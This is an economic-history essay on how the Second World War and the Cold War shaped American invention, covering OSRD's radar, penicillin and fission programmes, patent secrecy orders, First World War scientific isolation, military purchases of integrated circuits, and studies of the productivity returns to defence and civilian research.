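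OSRD also worked to get devices out of the laboratory. One office found manufacturers for trial batches, which ranged from a single radar set to thousands of rockets. Scientists went to the front with new equipment because soldiers testing it alone often misused it or drew the wrong conclusions. Relations with the armed services were not always good. The Naval Research Laboratory saw OSRD as a competitor, and the liaison officers between OSRD and the military changed jobs too often.

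### Radar

Radar detects a distant object by sending out radio waves and picking up the reflection. Scientists understood this principle well before the war, and the US Navy, the Army Signal Corps and a wealthy private physicist, Alfred Loomis, had all experimented with it. They lacked a powerful source of very short waves. British scientists developed one, the cavity magnetron, under the pressure of the war, and a British mission brought it to the United States in autumn 1940.

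OSRD's predecessor chose MIT as the site for a radar laboratory, later known as the Rad Lab. MIT had a few scientists with microwave experience and was close to an airport and the sea, although Boston was not a centre of the electronics industry. Work began on 10 November 1940, months before the contract was final, and by January 1941 the staff were tracking aircraft from the roof. The laboratory grew from about 20 scientists to more than 4,000 people. For two years they concentrated on advancing microwave technology, and from 1943 they moved towards engineering and production, exchanging staff with the manufacturers. OSRD supported more than 100 radar systems for use on land, at sea and in the air, and by 1945 the military had bought over $3 billion worth of radar. A separate laboratory at Harvard, with 800 staff at its peak, worked on jamming enemy radar.

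The Rad Lab estimated in its own 1946 history that it had made 25 years of progress in five. Nobody can check that figure, and the laboratory was judging its own work. The war clearly added money, people, and a customer who would take every improvement, and it made Britain willing to share a device that it would otherwise have guarded. But the laboratory took the physics of radio waves from peacetime research, and the people who came to MIT left other work to do so. By October 1941, 78 per cent of America's leading physicists were already involved in military research.

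### Penicillin

Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but when the war began no firm was making penicillin. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain had purified it in Oxford by about 1940, but they could not make enough for proper trials on patients, and wartime conditions prevented British drug companies from helping. Florey went to the United States in 1941. There he found a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, that had experience growing moulds, and A. N. Richards, who chaired OSRD's medical committee, promised him support.

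The committee backed both growing mould and synthesis, which meant working out the structure of the molecule and building it from chemicals. Most of its own research effort went into synthesis, which Richards and others expected to be cheaper and easier. The synthesis work involved nine firms, two universities and the Department of Agriculture. Many of the firms' contracts provided no money and dealt with sharing information and licensing patents.

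The problem with natural penicillin was production. Merck and Pfizer feared that the mould would contaminate their other products, and wanted better evidence before investing. OSRD officials passed on progress reports from Peoria, helped the firms obtain equipment and secured waivers from antitrust law so that they could cooperate. They also organised the clinical trials, which produced reports on more than 10,000 patients. The War Production Board, which ran industrial mobilisation, then approached 175 possible producers and worked with about 20. Building the plants cost $30 million, nearly three-quarters of it private money, though the government let firms write off the investment quickly against tax.

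According to James Phinney Baxter's 1946 history of OSRD, penicillin output in 1942 was about 40 million units a month, enough for roughly 40 patients at about a million units each. By June 1945 it was nearly 650 billion units a month, enough for 650,000. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than a dollar. Chemists failed to synthesise penicillin during the war, although what they learned helped in developing new penicillins in the 1950s. Some firms also reportedly hesitated to build plants for growing mould because a synthetic drug might soon make them obsolete.

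Penicillin is a strong example of war speeding up adoption. The discovery was thirteen years old when Florey travelled to the United States, and the purification work had begun as a university project before the war. The war gave rival companies a reason to solve a manufacturing problem together, with the army as a guaranteed buyer. Someone would probably have solved it later without the war, but how much later is a guess.

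### Nuclear fission

The atomic bomb also began with peacetime science. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Germany in 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result early in 1939. American work stayed small until 1941, partly because members of Bush's committee doubted that it was a good use of scarce physicists. After Pearl Harbor, OSRD pursued five ways of making material for a bomb, and in 1942 its scientists proposed pilot plants for all five before proving that any would work at scale.

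In December 1942 a team in Chicago ran the first controlled chain reaction, but their reactor would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. OSRD dropped two of the five methods in 1943, and in May of that year the army's Manhattan Project took over its contracts. The first bomb exploded in New Mexico in July 1945, less than seven years after Hahn and Strassmann's experiment. Physicists would very likely have built a reactor without a war, but it is much harder to imagine a peacetime government paying for several enormous plants while the research was still under way.

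### Patenting after the war

Three famous successes are weak evidence of how the other contracts turned out or whether the effort had lasting effects. In *America, Jump-started*, published in its final form in the *American Economic Review* in 2023, Gross and Sampat use patents to examine both questions. They divided US invention into clusters, each a combination of a county and a technology, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT and Harvard. For each cluster they calculated the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that came from OSRD research. They then used a difference-in-differences design to compare patenting from 1930 to 1970 in clusters with higher and lower shares.

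Before 1940, patenting grew at the same rate in the clusters that would later do more OSRD research and in the others. During the war it rose sharply in the clusters with more OSRD research, fell back when the war ended, and then grew faster than in the others. By 1970 the funded clusters were taking out 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than clusters without OSRD funding. Clusters with twice the OSRD share patented about 20 per cent more in 1960 and 30 per cent more in 1970. In Middlesex County, communications patents rose almost thirty-fold during the war, returned to their pre-war level, and by 1965 were more than ten times that level.

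OSRD did not choose its contractors at random, so its clusters might have done well anyway. Gross and Sampat reply that officials chose contractors to meet short-term military needs, and that the chosen places had more patents before the war, but their patenting was not growing faster. The results also hold without leading states such as Massachusetts or California. However, Gross and Sampat measure OSRD's presence by patents rather than spending, so a cluster where the research succeeded counts as more heavily funded than one where it failed. Places that were good at turning research into patents during the war may have been good at it afterwards too.

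The gains came entirely from the 5 per cent of counties that had already patented most in the 1930s, and mainly from electrical and electronic technology.

### Why the gap kept growing

The effect of a research programme that ended in the 1940s would be expected to fade, so Gross and Sampat looked for what kept the clusters growing. Patents that built directly on OSRD inventions do not explain the growth, which came from patents that did not cite those inventions. Wartime contractors do not explain it either, because other firms accounted for most of it. Post-war federal research funding went to many of the same places, but controlling for it does not change the estimates, and clusters that received little grew about as much as those that received a lot.

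Gross and Sampat conclude that the cause was agglomeration, the advantage that firms and inventors get from being near others in the same field. A wartime laboratory leaves behind engineers, equipment and companies with experience of a new technology. New firms settle nearby to hire those engineers, and their presence makes the area more attractive to other firms. Consistent with this, new firms began to patent in the funded clusters, and firms from other counties or other fields moved research there. By the late 1960s, patents from these clusters received about a quarter more of their citations from within the same cluster than the average patent did. Patenting also became less dependent on a single dominant company. However, Gross and Sampat could not follow individual engineers from job to job, so the evidence for the central step in their explanation is indirect.

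### Relative gains and national invention

These results measure the gap between clusters, which can widen simply because research moved from one to another, as in the earlier example of radio and textiles. Gross and Sampat raise this problem, and found that patenting fell after the war in clusters with little OSRD research, so some of the growth in other clusters may have come from those places. They also found that, in 1980, counties with OSRD research had roughly 90 per cent more jobs in the related electrical industries, but they cannot separate new jobs from jobs that would otherwise have existed elsewhere.

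To get closer to a national answer, they compared American patenting with patenting in Britain and France, technology by technology. After the war US patenting in the fields with most OSRD research was over 40 per cent higher relative to those countries. The calculation takes a difference three times: before and after the war, between funded and other fields, and between the United States and abroad. Imagine that every group had 100 patents a year before the war, and then gained these (invented) numbers:

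| Country | Fields with OSRD research | Other fields | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +70 | +10 | 60 |
| Britain and France | +30 | +20 | 10 |

The estimate is 60 − 10 = 50 patents. If the American figures would have matched the foreign ones without OSRD, the funded fields gained 40 patents and the other fields lost 10, so the country gained 30 rather than 50. Gross and Sampat's comparison of American and foreign inventors at the US patent office gives a hint of such a loss, as American patenting in lightly funded fields may have fallen slightly. Britain and France had also been through the war, so they are a poor guide to what would have happened in America in peacetime, especially if the war hurt their electronics research more than their research in other fields.

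The foreign comparison makes it less likely that the findings only reflect rapid growth in electronics everywhere, and it supports the claim that OSRD moved American invention towards electronics and communications. Whether Americans invented more in total remains open, and depends partly on how much civilian work the war displaced and how many inventions secrecy orders hid.

### Medical research

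OSRD's medical committee accounted for only around 5 per cent of the agency's spending, with about 590 contracts worth some $400 million in 2024 prices. Gross and Sampat (2025), in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, judge its wartime record to be mixed. The effort to make synthetic penicillin failed. The malaria programme examined more than 14,000 compounds, but soldiers ended up taking atabrine, an existing drug. Chloroquine, another result of the programme, came too late for the war but transformed malaria treatment afterwards. Military medicine as a whole improved enormously. American forces lost about as many people to disease as to injury in the First World War, but only about 7 to disease for every 100 to injury in the Second.

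Gross and Sampat studied the longer-term effects by sorting 5.5 million scientific publications from 1930 to 1970 by subject and comparing subjects that had wartime contracts with those that had none. In well-established subjects, publications rose during the war and then gradually returned to their 1940 level by 1970. In subjects little studied in the 1930s, such as antibiotics, the wartime contracts led to 50 to 100 per cent more publications a year until at least 1970. Laboratory science grew as well as clinical work, although the committee had paid for practical results.

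The war might have drawn scientists to these subjects even without contracts, because soldiers' illnesses created a demand for treatments. Gross and Sampat tested this by looking at the First World War, when the army faced many medical problems but there was no comparable programme. They found little sign that research on those problems grew afterwards. This is evidence that money and coordination mattered more than the war itself, though American medical science was much less developed in 1918 and may have been less able to respond.

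The war also changed drug companies. Pfizer, which had mainly made chemicals such as citric acid, joined the penicillin effort because it knew how to run fermentation tanks, and after the war it became a pharmaceutical company. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* (2025), drug categories that the committee had worked on produced one to two more new drugs a year in the 1950s than other categories. As with patents, these comparisons between subjects do not measure the effect on total innovation.

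### When the model works

In *Organizing Crisis Innovation*, Gross and Sampat name several conditions that favoured OSRD, and they do not think a government can copy it for every problem. The American economy was running normally, unlike Britain's or Germany's. OSRD's predecessor had started almost eighteen months before Pearl Harbor. Scientists had built up basic knowledge that the agency could apply, and the research community was small enough for Bush and his colleagues to know whom to ask. The military was the main customer, so it could say what it needed and put the results to use. Money was hardly a constraint, and Bush had direct access to the president.

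They admit that nobody can tell which of these conditions was essential, because there was no comparable American war effort without OSRD. Much of the history also comes from people who ran the agency and wanted the public to remember it well. Still, some of the conditions are clearly absent elsewhere. Cutting carbon emissions, for example, depends on millions of buyers with different needs, and an agency that is good at supplying one army may be of little help. OSRD's haste also led to practices that would be unacceptable now, including medical experiments on prisoners.

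The right approach varied even within OSRD. The agency concentrated radar research in one place because a radar set's parts must work together, but it spread the testing of thousands of malaria compounds widely because that work was easy to divide. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) treats this choice between concentrated and distributed funding as one of four main trade-offs in a crisis, along with who sets priorities, who owns the patents, and how to handle the disruption to other research. Gross and Sampat think the American response to COVID-19 succeeded in its narrow aim of developing vaccines, but might have done better with a single agency running a wider range of projects.

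### Ukraine's drones

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine has developed drones in a far more decentralised way. Hundreds of firms, volunteer groups and army workshops build them cheaply, largely from commercial parts, and the soldiers who fly them can report faults directly to the makers. In 2023 the government launched Brave1, which gives developers grants and connects them with military units.

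The speed at which drones change depends in large part on the enemy. Russian jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so makers keep changing frequencies and software, and soldiers and manufacturers say the changes come weeks or months apart. In 2024 Russian forces began to use drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. Ukrainian developers were testing their own versions by the end of that year. By comparison, the Rad Lab had a working radar set on its roof within about two months, but took more than two years to shift its main effort towards engineering and production. Developers can change small drones faster because the drones are cheap and a workshop can alter one part without redesigning the rest.

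This speed comes mostly from adaptation. The motors, cameras and radios already existed, and Ukrainian makers combined them in new ways for a new purpose, much as American aircraft plants borrowed methods from car factories. Counting new versions also exaggerates progress, because a drone with a new frequency may only regain the performance lost to jamming.

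## Civilian research displaced, kept secret or cut off by war

The radar sets and doses of penicillin that wartime programmes produced are much easier to count than the discoveries people would have made otherwise. War takes researchers away from civilian problems, governments keep some of the remaining inventions secret, and news of foreign discoveries stops arriving. Economic historians have looked for these losses in industries where patenting fell, applications that the patent office held back, and scientific papers that no longer cited work from enemy countries.

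### Researchers who moved to war work

During the American Civil War (1861–65), inventors moved to military work although the federal government directed little of the economy. Khan (2015), in *The Impact of War on Resource Allocation*, found that the war gave people who could have done valuable civilian work an incentive to switch to military technologies. Meanwhile, inventors' financial returns fell, and people moved around the country less. Khan describes the result as a significant but temporary misallocation of resources.

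The total number of patents does not show this shift. *War Mobilization and its Impact on Patenting in the United States* (Field, 2019) reports that the patent office granted an average of 4,162 patents a year from 1861 to 1865, compared with 3,156 from 1855 to 1860. Grants fell by about a quarter in the first two years, partly because inventors in the Confederate states had dropped out, and then reached record levels in 1864 and 1865. But some of the new patents were for weapons, and others for better artificial limbs, which people needed only because of the war.

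In the Second World War the total fell as well. US patenting was down by nearly half in 1943, as Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, shows. Some of the remaining patents came from government-funded war research, so other invention must have fallen even further. Field's figures for patents granted show where the losses were:

| Industry | Patents a year, 1932–40 | Patents a year, 1941–48 | Change |
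|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 2,411 | 1,393 | −42% |
| Fabricated metals | 4,586 | 2,761 | −40% |
| Rubber and plastics | 1,852 | 1,116 | −40% |
| Machinery, except office machines | 13,590 | 8,629 | −37% |
| Petroleum | 107 | 72 | −33% |
| Radio and television | 184 | 133 | −28% |
| Instruments | 2,431 | 1,759 | −28% |
| Chemicals | 3,260 | 2,976 | −9% |

Aircraft and ships were the exceptions, as patenting in both hardly changed compared with 1934–40. Field takes this as evidence that the fall elsewhere did not come from a shortage of patent lawyers or a breakdown at the patent office. Surprisingly, aircraft patents did not rise despite heavy government spending on aircraft.

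Other scholars have blamed the slump in patenting on court decisions of the late 1930s that made patents less valuable by forcing some companies to license them. Field's comparison does not rule this out, because the decisions could have hurt some industries more than others. The figures also go by grant date, so secrecy orders pushed some wartime inventions into later years. Gross's count uses application dates, which avoids that problem, and still shows a deep slump.

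Television is one of the clearer cases of war interrupting a civilian technology. In May 1941, seven months before Pearl Harbor, General Electric ended all its research on civilian radio and television to concentrate on military orders. In Britain, the BBC closed its television service in September 1939 and reopened it in June 1946. But military work also helped television, because the American company RCA developed a far more sensitive camera tube, the image orthicon, for military use, and broadcasters adopted it after the war.

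Car makers also stopped work on new models for thirty months, until the autumn of 1944, and their 1946 and 1947 models differed little from those of 1941.

### Secrecy orders

On 1 July 1940 Congress allowed the US patent office to withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to publish the invention. Examiners sent any application that seemed to concern national defence to reviewers from the army and navy, the War Production Board, the Office of Scientific Research and Development and the wartime petroleum agency. If any of them recommended secrecy, the office stopped examining the application and sent the inventor a letter forbidding disclosure.

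From 1941, an inventor who disobeyed a secrecy order could lose the patent, pay a fine of up to $10,000 and spend up to two years in prison. The inventor could not appeal, but could offer the invention to the government and ask for payment if the Patent Office eventually granted a patent. The office could lift an order only after all four bodies agreed, a process that took two to six months, so officials tended to leave orders in place.

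The office had issued 11,182 secrecy orders by mid-June 1945, about one for every 25 applications. But between 1942 and 1944 it made secret a quarter to a third of applications in computing and communications, the category that included radar. For synthetic resins and rubber, the annual share peaked at 62 per cent. Most of the orders ended on 30 November 1945, and fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mainly on nuclear inventions.

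Gross could not measure the effect on later invention simply by comparing secret patents with public ones, because officials had picked out the more important inventions, which would have attracted more citations anyway. Instead, he used the fact that secrecy ended on the same date for all of them, so an application from 1940 could stay hidden for five years and one from early 1945 for less than one. For each year, he compared secret patents with public patents in the same technical class, and tested whether the secret ones did worse by comparison the longer they had been hidden.

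Among inventors without OSRD contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely ever to be cited than those from 1940, relative to public patents. OSRD contractors showed no such difference, perhaps because they could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. The citation record starts in 1947, so this measure misses any earlier work that built on the inventions. Gross also traced new technical words from patent titles into later patents and found a similar pattern, though the sample was small.

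The orders also changed what firms worked on. Gross compared firms before and after the war by the share of their wartime applications that was made secret. A firm that had all its applications in a field made secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–50 than a firm with almost none made secret, allowing for their records in the early 1930s. For firms with fewer than 20 pre-war patents, the difference was 67 points. Most firms had only some of their applications made secret, so the usual effect was smaller. OSRD contractors showed no clear effect.

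Such firms may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead of patents. Gross thinks they did less research, because the effect was concentrated among small firms, and a switch to trade secrets should have been more common among large ones. This evidence is indirect, since he has no figures for research spending.

Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical company, for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About one in ten of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical catalogue, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. The secrecy orders seem to have worked as a security measure, since words from secret patents became common in books and other patents only from 1945.

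### The First World War's break in international science

The First World War cut off scientists in the Allied countries from research in Germany, Austria-Hungary and their partners, and vice versa, even without secrecy orders. Before 1914, German scientists had won more than 40 per cent of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, British scientists 20 per cent and French scientists 15 per cent. During the war, scientists on both sides worked on poison gas. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, including 14 Nobel laureates in science, signed a manifesto defending their country's military actions. Allied scientists responded after the war with a boycott that barred their former enemies from international associations and most conferences. The boycott officially ended in June 1926.

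Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used the stamps that Harvard's librarians put on arriving journals to measure how long delivery took. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war, about 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. Delivery of the British journal *Nature* slowed from 10 days to 27. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

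Scientists then cited much less recent work from the enemy side. Across some 35,000 papers, the share of citations going to such work fell by 22 percentage points relative to the share going to research from the author's own country, a drop of about 85 per cent from the pre-war level. Scientists seem not to have seen the new papers, rather than to have shunned them out of hostility, because they went on citing enemy papers from before the war at about the usual rate.

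Iaria and colleagues then tested whether this hurt their own research. They followed 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914, and used prewar citations to measure how much each field in each country depended on leading research from abroad. They counted the 1 per cent of papers that went on to receive the most citations as leading research. American biochemists, for example, relied heavily on German work, while American biologists relied mainly on American and British work. The study then used difference-in-differences to compare more and less dependent fields before and after 1914.

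The estimates imply that American biochemists published about a third fewer papers in leading journals than they would have if their output had moved in line with that of American biologists. Italian physicists depended on enemy research more than almost anyone, and their implied loss was 55 per cent compared with a field that relied only on leading research from home. Losing access to the top 1 per cent of papers did about twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3 per cent. Scientists in the most dependent fields also lost nearly all their chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel nomination, though such papers were so rare that this result depends on a few hundred people.

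To measure the effect on technology, Iaria and colleagues searched 2.5 million US patents for words that had first appeared in the titles of scientific papers. One was "magnetron", which the American physicist Albert Hull used in a 1923 title and which later appeared more than 9,500 times in patents. After 1914, scientists who had depended on enemy research introduced fewer words that inventors later used. The drop was modest, about 0.05 of a standard deviation for American biochemists relative to biologists.

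War could have disrupted these fields in other ways, such as by taking away students or drawing professors into weapons work. The results hardly change after excluding chemists, who did most of the weapons research, or after adjusting for each country's war deaths. Obituaries show no unusual death rate among the scientists who had relied on foreign work. Because the study compares fields, it does not measure the total loss to world science. Some of the damage also came from the boycott, which scientists chose to continue for years after the fighting ended.

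### What recovered after the wars

Civilian invention usually recovered quickly. It caught up rapidly after the Civil War, and Khan concludes that the war did not hold back later technological progress for long. The increase in American patenting after 1948 was less impressive, because in metals and machinery patenting only returned to its 1930s level.

A field that returns to its prewar rate of invention does not make up for the work lost during the war. Suppose a field normally produces 100 inventions a year, produces 60 a year during five years of war, and then goes back to 100. It is then 200 inventions behind, or two years of normal output, and it stays behind unless it produces more than 100 a year for a while.

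Diebolt and Pellier, in *Patents in the Long Run*, are more positive about war's effects. They searched patent records from France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States for sudden changes, and found that the end of a war usually brought a lasting rise in applications. This happened in Britain and France after both world wars. They conclude that there would have been fewer patents without wars and the first patent laws.

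But applications had often fallen during the fighting. EHNE, an online encyclopaedia of European history, reports that they fell between 1914 and 1918 in countries including France, Germany and Austria. If applications fall gradually from 100 to 50 a year, then jump back to 100 when peace comes, a search for sudden breaks may find only the jump. Removing the jump would then give an estimate of 50 a year without the war, wrongly crediting the war with the other 50. Germany's rise in 1950 was clearly a recovery like this, because its patent office had been closed from 1945 to 1949.

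Patents kept secret for longer received fewer citations from inventions filed three or four years later, but the gap faded among inventions filed after that. Gross calls the loss a missing generation of follow-on work. The effect on firms lasted longer, and those with many secret applications were still less likely to patent in the affected fields in the late 1950s, perhaps because moving researchers and equipment back would have cost too much. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, so the national loss may have been small, but Gross had no clean comparison to measure it.

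Scientific contact took about a decade to recover. By 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as fast as before the war, and Germany sent 106 mathematicians to the 1928 International Congress of Mathematicians, after sending none in 1920 or 1924. The scientists who had depended on enemy research had not regained their relative productivity by 1930, when the data end. Their fields may still have recovered, because Iaria and colleagues followed only people who already had university posts in 1914 and so left out younger scientists who started work after the war, when the journals were arriving again.

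## Military research during the Cold War

During the two world wars, governments suddenly moved researchers to military problems and released most of them a few years later. The Cold War lasted four decades, and from the late 1940s the United States paid for military research year after year while its factories went on making cars and television sets and its universities kept their students.

Military money reached civilian technology mainly through research contracts, which pay a company or university whether or not the research succeeds, and purchase orders, which pay only for a finished product. When a government makes it known that it will buy early and pay well, companies have a reason to fund the research themselves, and the first orders give them the volume they need to lower their costs through production experience. In microchips, research contracts and purchases had quite different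 results.

### Integrated circuits

A transistor is a small switch or amplifier made of a semiconductor such as silicon. An integrated circuit, or chip, combines many transistors and their connections in one piece of material.

Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947 because it wanted something better than mechanical relays for telephone exchanges. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic 1988), a RAND Corporation case study, cites several accounts that found no evidence that military demand prompted the invention. But Bell's physicists built on wartime radar research into semiconducting materials (Mowery 2011, *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*). Bell's managers feared that the armed services would classify the transistor and keep it out of civilian markets, so they told the services about it only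 shortly before the public announcement. The services did not ask for secrecy. In 1951 they helped pay to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings of a Bell symposium on the transistor, and by 1953 the Department of Defense was funding trial production lines at five companies.

The armed services wanted smaller and more reliable electronics. A 1952 study found that 60 per cent of the navy's electronic equipment was not working properly because of faulty vacuum tubes, the bulky glass devices that transistors later replaced. The navy spent about $5 million on Project Tinkertoy, which succeeded technically but was obsolete by the time it ended in 1953. The army spent $26 million on another approach between 1957 and 1963, and the air force tried a third. The integrated circuit came from outside these programmes. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first working one in 1958 without government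 money, and in 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor found a practical way to manufacture it.

Kilby's employer, Texas Instruments, knew that the armed services wanted an integrated circuit, and Mowery compares the prospect of large orders to a prize. Established electronics companies received most federal research contracts. In 1959 new firms received 22 per cent of them but made 63 per cent of semiconductor sales. A 1977 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quoted by Slomovic, concluded that hardly any major semiconductor innovation had come directly from a defence-sponsored project. Research contracts did have indirect benefits that a count of inventions leaves out, such as training scientists and engineers.

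Private buyers were sceptical of the first chips. IBM, the largest private customer for semiconductors, decided not to use them in its new System/360 computers. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, early chips were fairly slow and cost many times more than the separate transistors they replaced, so they suited only buyers who badly needed to save weight and power. In 1962 the space agency NASA chose them for the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon, and the air force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile. Slomovic gives the resulting sales, of which the government figures up to 1964 are estimates:

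| Year | Chips sold to the federal government ($ million) | Chips sold to everyone else ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

The exact shares are uncertain. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) put the military market at only about 65 per cent of sales in 1964. In either case, government purchases kept growing, and their share fell because sales to everyone else rose from about $6 million in 1964 to $197 million in 1968. The magazine also reported that many early chips had cost more than $100, and that by late 1965 a company could buy a simple one for industrial use for a dollar. These were not identical products, but prices clearly fell steeply.

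The cost of making early semiconductor devices fell by 20 to 30 per cent each time total output doubled, according to figures that Mowery cites. In an invented example, the thousandth chip costs $100 to make, each doubling cuts the cost by 25 per cent, and civilian firms will pay $32. The cost reaches about $32 after four doublings, at the 16,000th chip. Somebody has to buy the 15,000 chips in between at a higher price than civilian firms will pay.

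A manufacturer could sell those chips at a loss and hope to recover the money later, but its rivals might learn the same methods without paying for them. Know-how spread easily, partly because AT&T licensed its patents cheaply under a 1956 antitrust settlement and the armed services encouraged "second-sourcing", in which another company learned to make the same device. Instead, the government covered the early losses by paying high prices and paying in advance, and its engineers reported faults to the makers.

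Military orders probably explain only part of the fall in chip prices. Lafond and colleagues attributed about half of the fall in the cost of military products to experience, and computer makers would have wanted cheap chips even without the Minuteman. The orders probably made chips cheap some years earlier than civilian demand would have, but it is hard to say how many.

The government also lost influence as the market grew. It bought 48 per cent of American semiconductors in 1960 and 12 per cent in 1977. By 1979 the Pentagon was struggling to keep up with commercial chips and started its own development programme, which had cost nearly $1 billion by 1988. Security rules restricted what participants could sell to civilians, and Intel refused to take part. General Electric was working on similar chips at its own expense, about a year behind the military schedule. Early government purchases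 seem to matter most when a technology has few other customers.

### Ruttan's six technologies

Ruttan examined the American system of mass production, aircraft, space technology, information technology, the internet and nuclear power, and concluded that military research and purchasing had been a major source of new technology for much of American industry.

Ruttan's account of aircraft is more qualified than that conclusion. He gave private inventors the main role at the start, since the Wright brothers paid for their own work, and thought the First World War produced few revolutionary designs. When wartime orders ended, American output fell from 14,020 aircraft in 1918 to 328 in 1920, and Ruttan credited orders from the army and the Post Office with preventing a complete collapse. A government research committee, NASA's predecessor, then developed better propellers, wings and engine covers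 for both military and civilian aircraft. But the same committee had dismissed jet engines in 1923, and Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany began developing them with little or no government help. Military money became important once the engines worked, and the Boeing 707 airliner grew out of an experimental jet bomber.

Ruttan concluded that commercial aircraft would have arrived more slowly between the wars without military support. In a 2015 review of Ruttan's book, José Luis Ricón stressed that this is a much weaker claim than that they would never have arrived. He also pointed out that the committee's scientists would otherwise have been working on something else.

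The book's six technologies all succeeded, so it cannot show how often military programmes fail, as Tinkertoy did, or what civilian inventions the country missed because its engineers were building missiles. The American defence budget was also so large during the Cold War that almost any important technology was likely to receive some military money. To show that the money made a difference, researchers need to compare times when it rose with times when it did not.

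### Military build-ups over 125 years

Antolin-Diaz and Surico made that comparison for the whole American economy, using quarterly data from 1890 to 2015. They started from a series of news about military spending compiled by the economists Valerie Ramey and Sarah Zubairy. It records when events such as the outbreak of the Korean War changed expected defence spending, and by how much. The dates matter because companies may respond to a build-up before the government spends the money.

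They then used a statistical model that predicts each quarter's output, productivity, government spending and other variables from the previous fifteen years of data. When military news arrived that the model had not predicted, they tracked the other variables over the next fifteen years. This method measures the effect of the news if nothing else that affects productivity tended to change at the same time. Foreign wars are useful here because the state of the American economy seldom causes them.

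Total factor productivity (TFP), patents and private investment fell in the first years after a military build-up began. TFP then recovered, slipped back between the fifth and eighth years as government spending returned to normal, and later began a longer rise. When a build-up raised government spending by 1 per cent of GDP in its first year, output was about 0.4 per cent higher after two years, 0.2 per cent higher after five and 0.4 per cent higher after ten. Each extra dollar of government spending was associated with about 60 cents of extra output over the first year and about $1.80 over fifteen years, though the long-run figure is very uncertain.

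The early fall is consistent with older work. In 1998 Valerie Ramey and Matthew Shapiro found that manufacturing productivity fell after the American military build-ups that began in 1950, 1965 and 1980. They attributed such effects to the cost of moving machinery between industries, which is close to Field's explanation for the decline between 1941 and 1948.

Antolin-Diaz and Surico attribute the later rise to research. Early in a military build-up, most of the extra money goes to other things, and research's share of government spending falls. But ten years later, research is the only major kind of public spending that is still clearly higher.

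They tested the explanation by looking for unexpected increases in public research spending, whatever their cause. These increases cluster around the Manhattan Project, the Moon programme and President Reagan's missile defence programme, and correlate only weakly with the military news (0.17, where 1 would be a perfect match). The Korean War, for example, brought a large military build-up without such an increase. Output and TFP rose more, and for longer, after the research increases than after military build-ups, and the early fall in patents was not statistically significant.

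This is good evidence that public research can raise productivity without a war, but it does not show what happens without military rivalry. The Manhattan Project was a weapons programme, and competition with the Soviet Union was the main reason for the Moon landings.

The long-run effect of build-ups also depends on a few very large events. The effect remains if the calculation excludes the Second World War alone, or any two of the First World War, the Second World War and the Korean War. If it excludes all three, the effects on output and productivity become small and statistically insignificant. The 125 years of data contain only eight separate fifteen-year periods, too few to distinguish a permanent gain from one that fades slowly.

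### Civilian and defence research budgets

The research increases that Antolin-Diaz and Surico studied combine military and civilian work. Fieldhouse and Mertens separated the two in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, revised December 2025). They collected the research budgets that Congress approved for five major agencies from 1947 to 2019 and found 257 large changes. They read presidential speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why each change had happened, and set aside 46 that were reactions to the economy, such as research money in the 2009 stimulus, because productivity might have changed after those anyway. They followed productivity for fifteen years after each of the others, allowing for earlier trends.

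After an increase in civilian research budgets, TFP did not change noticeably for several years and then rose slowly. An increase large enough to raise the government's stock of research by 1 per cent left TFP about 0.2 per cent higher after fifteen years. (The stock is total past research spending, less an allowance for obsolete knowledge.) The intermediate steps came in a plausible order. The number of researchers was up to 0.5 per cent higher after three to eight years, and the number of new doctorates in science and engineering was more than 1 per cent higher after about ten years.

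Some of the gain came from new schools, universities and roads, because state and local governments built more of them after civilian research budgets rose. Fieldhouse and Mertens subtracted an estimate of that contribution. They concluded that a 1 per cent rise in the stock of civilian research by itself raises business output by about 0.06 per cent. That stock averaged 3.9 per cent of GDP, so 1 per cent of it is 0.039 per cent of GDP, and the return is roughly:

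0.06 ÷ 0.039 ≈ 1.5

An extra dollar of civilian research capital adds about $1.50 to output each year, a return of about 150 per cent. Fuller calculations put the return at 140 to 210 per cent, far above the estimated return on roads and other infrastructure. Government civilian research is estimated to account for at least a fifth of the growth in business total factor productivity since the Second World War.

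Much of the evidence comes from swings in NASA's budget, which were among the largest. Without NASA, the estimate for civilian research is about the same but less precise, and it is no longer statistically significant if the calculation also estimates the effect of defence research.

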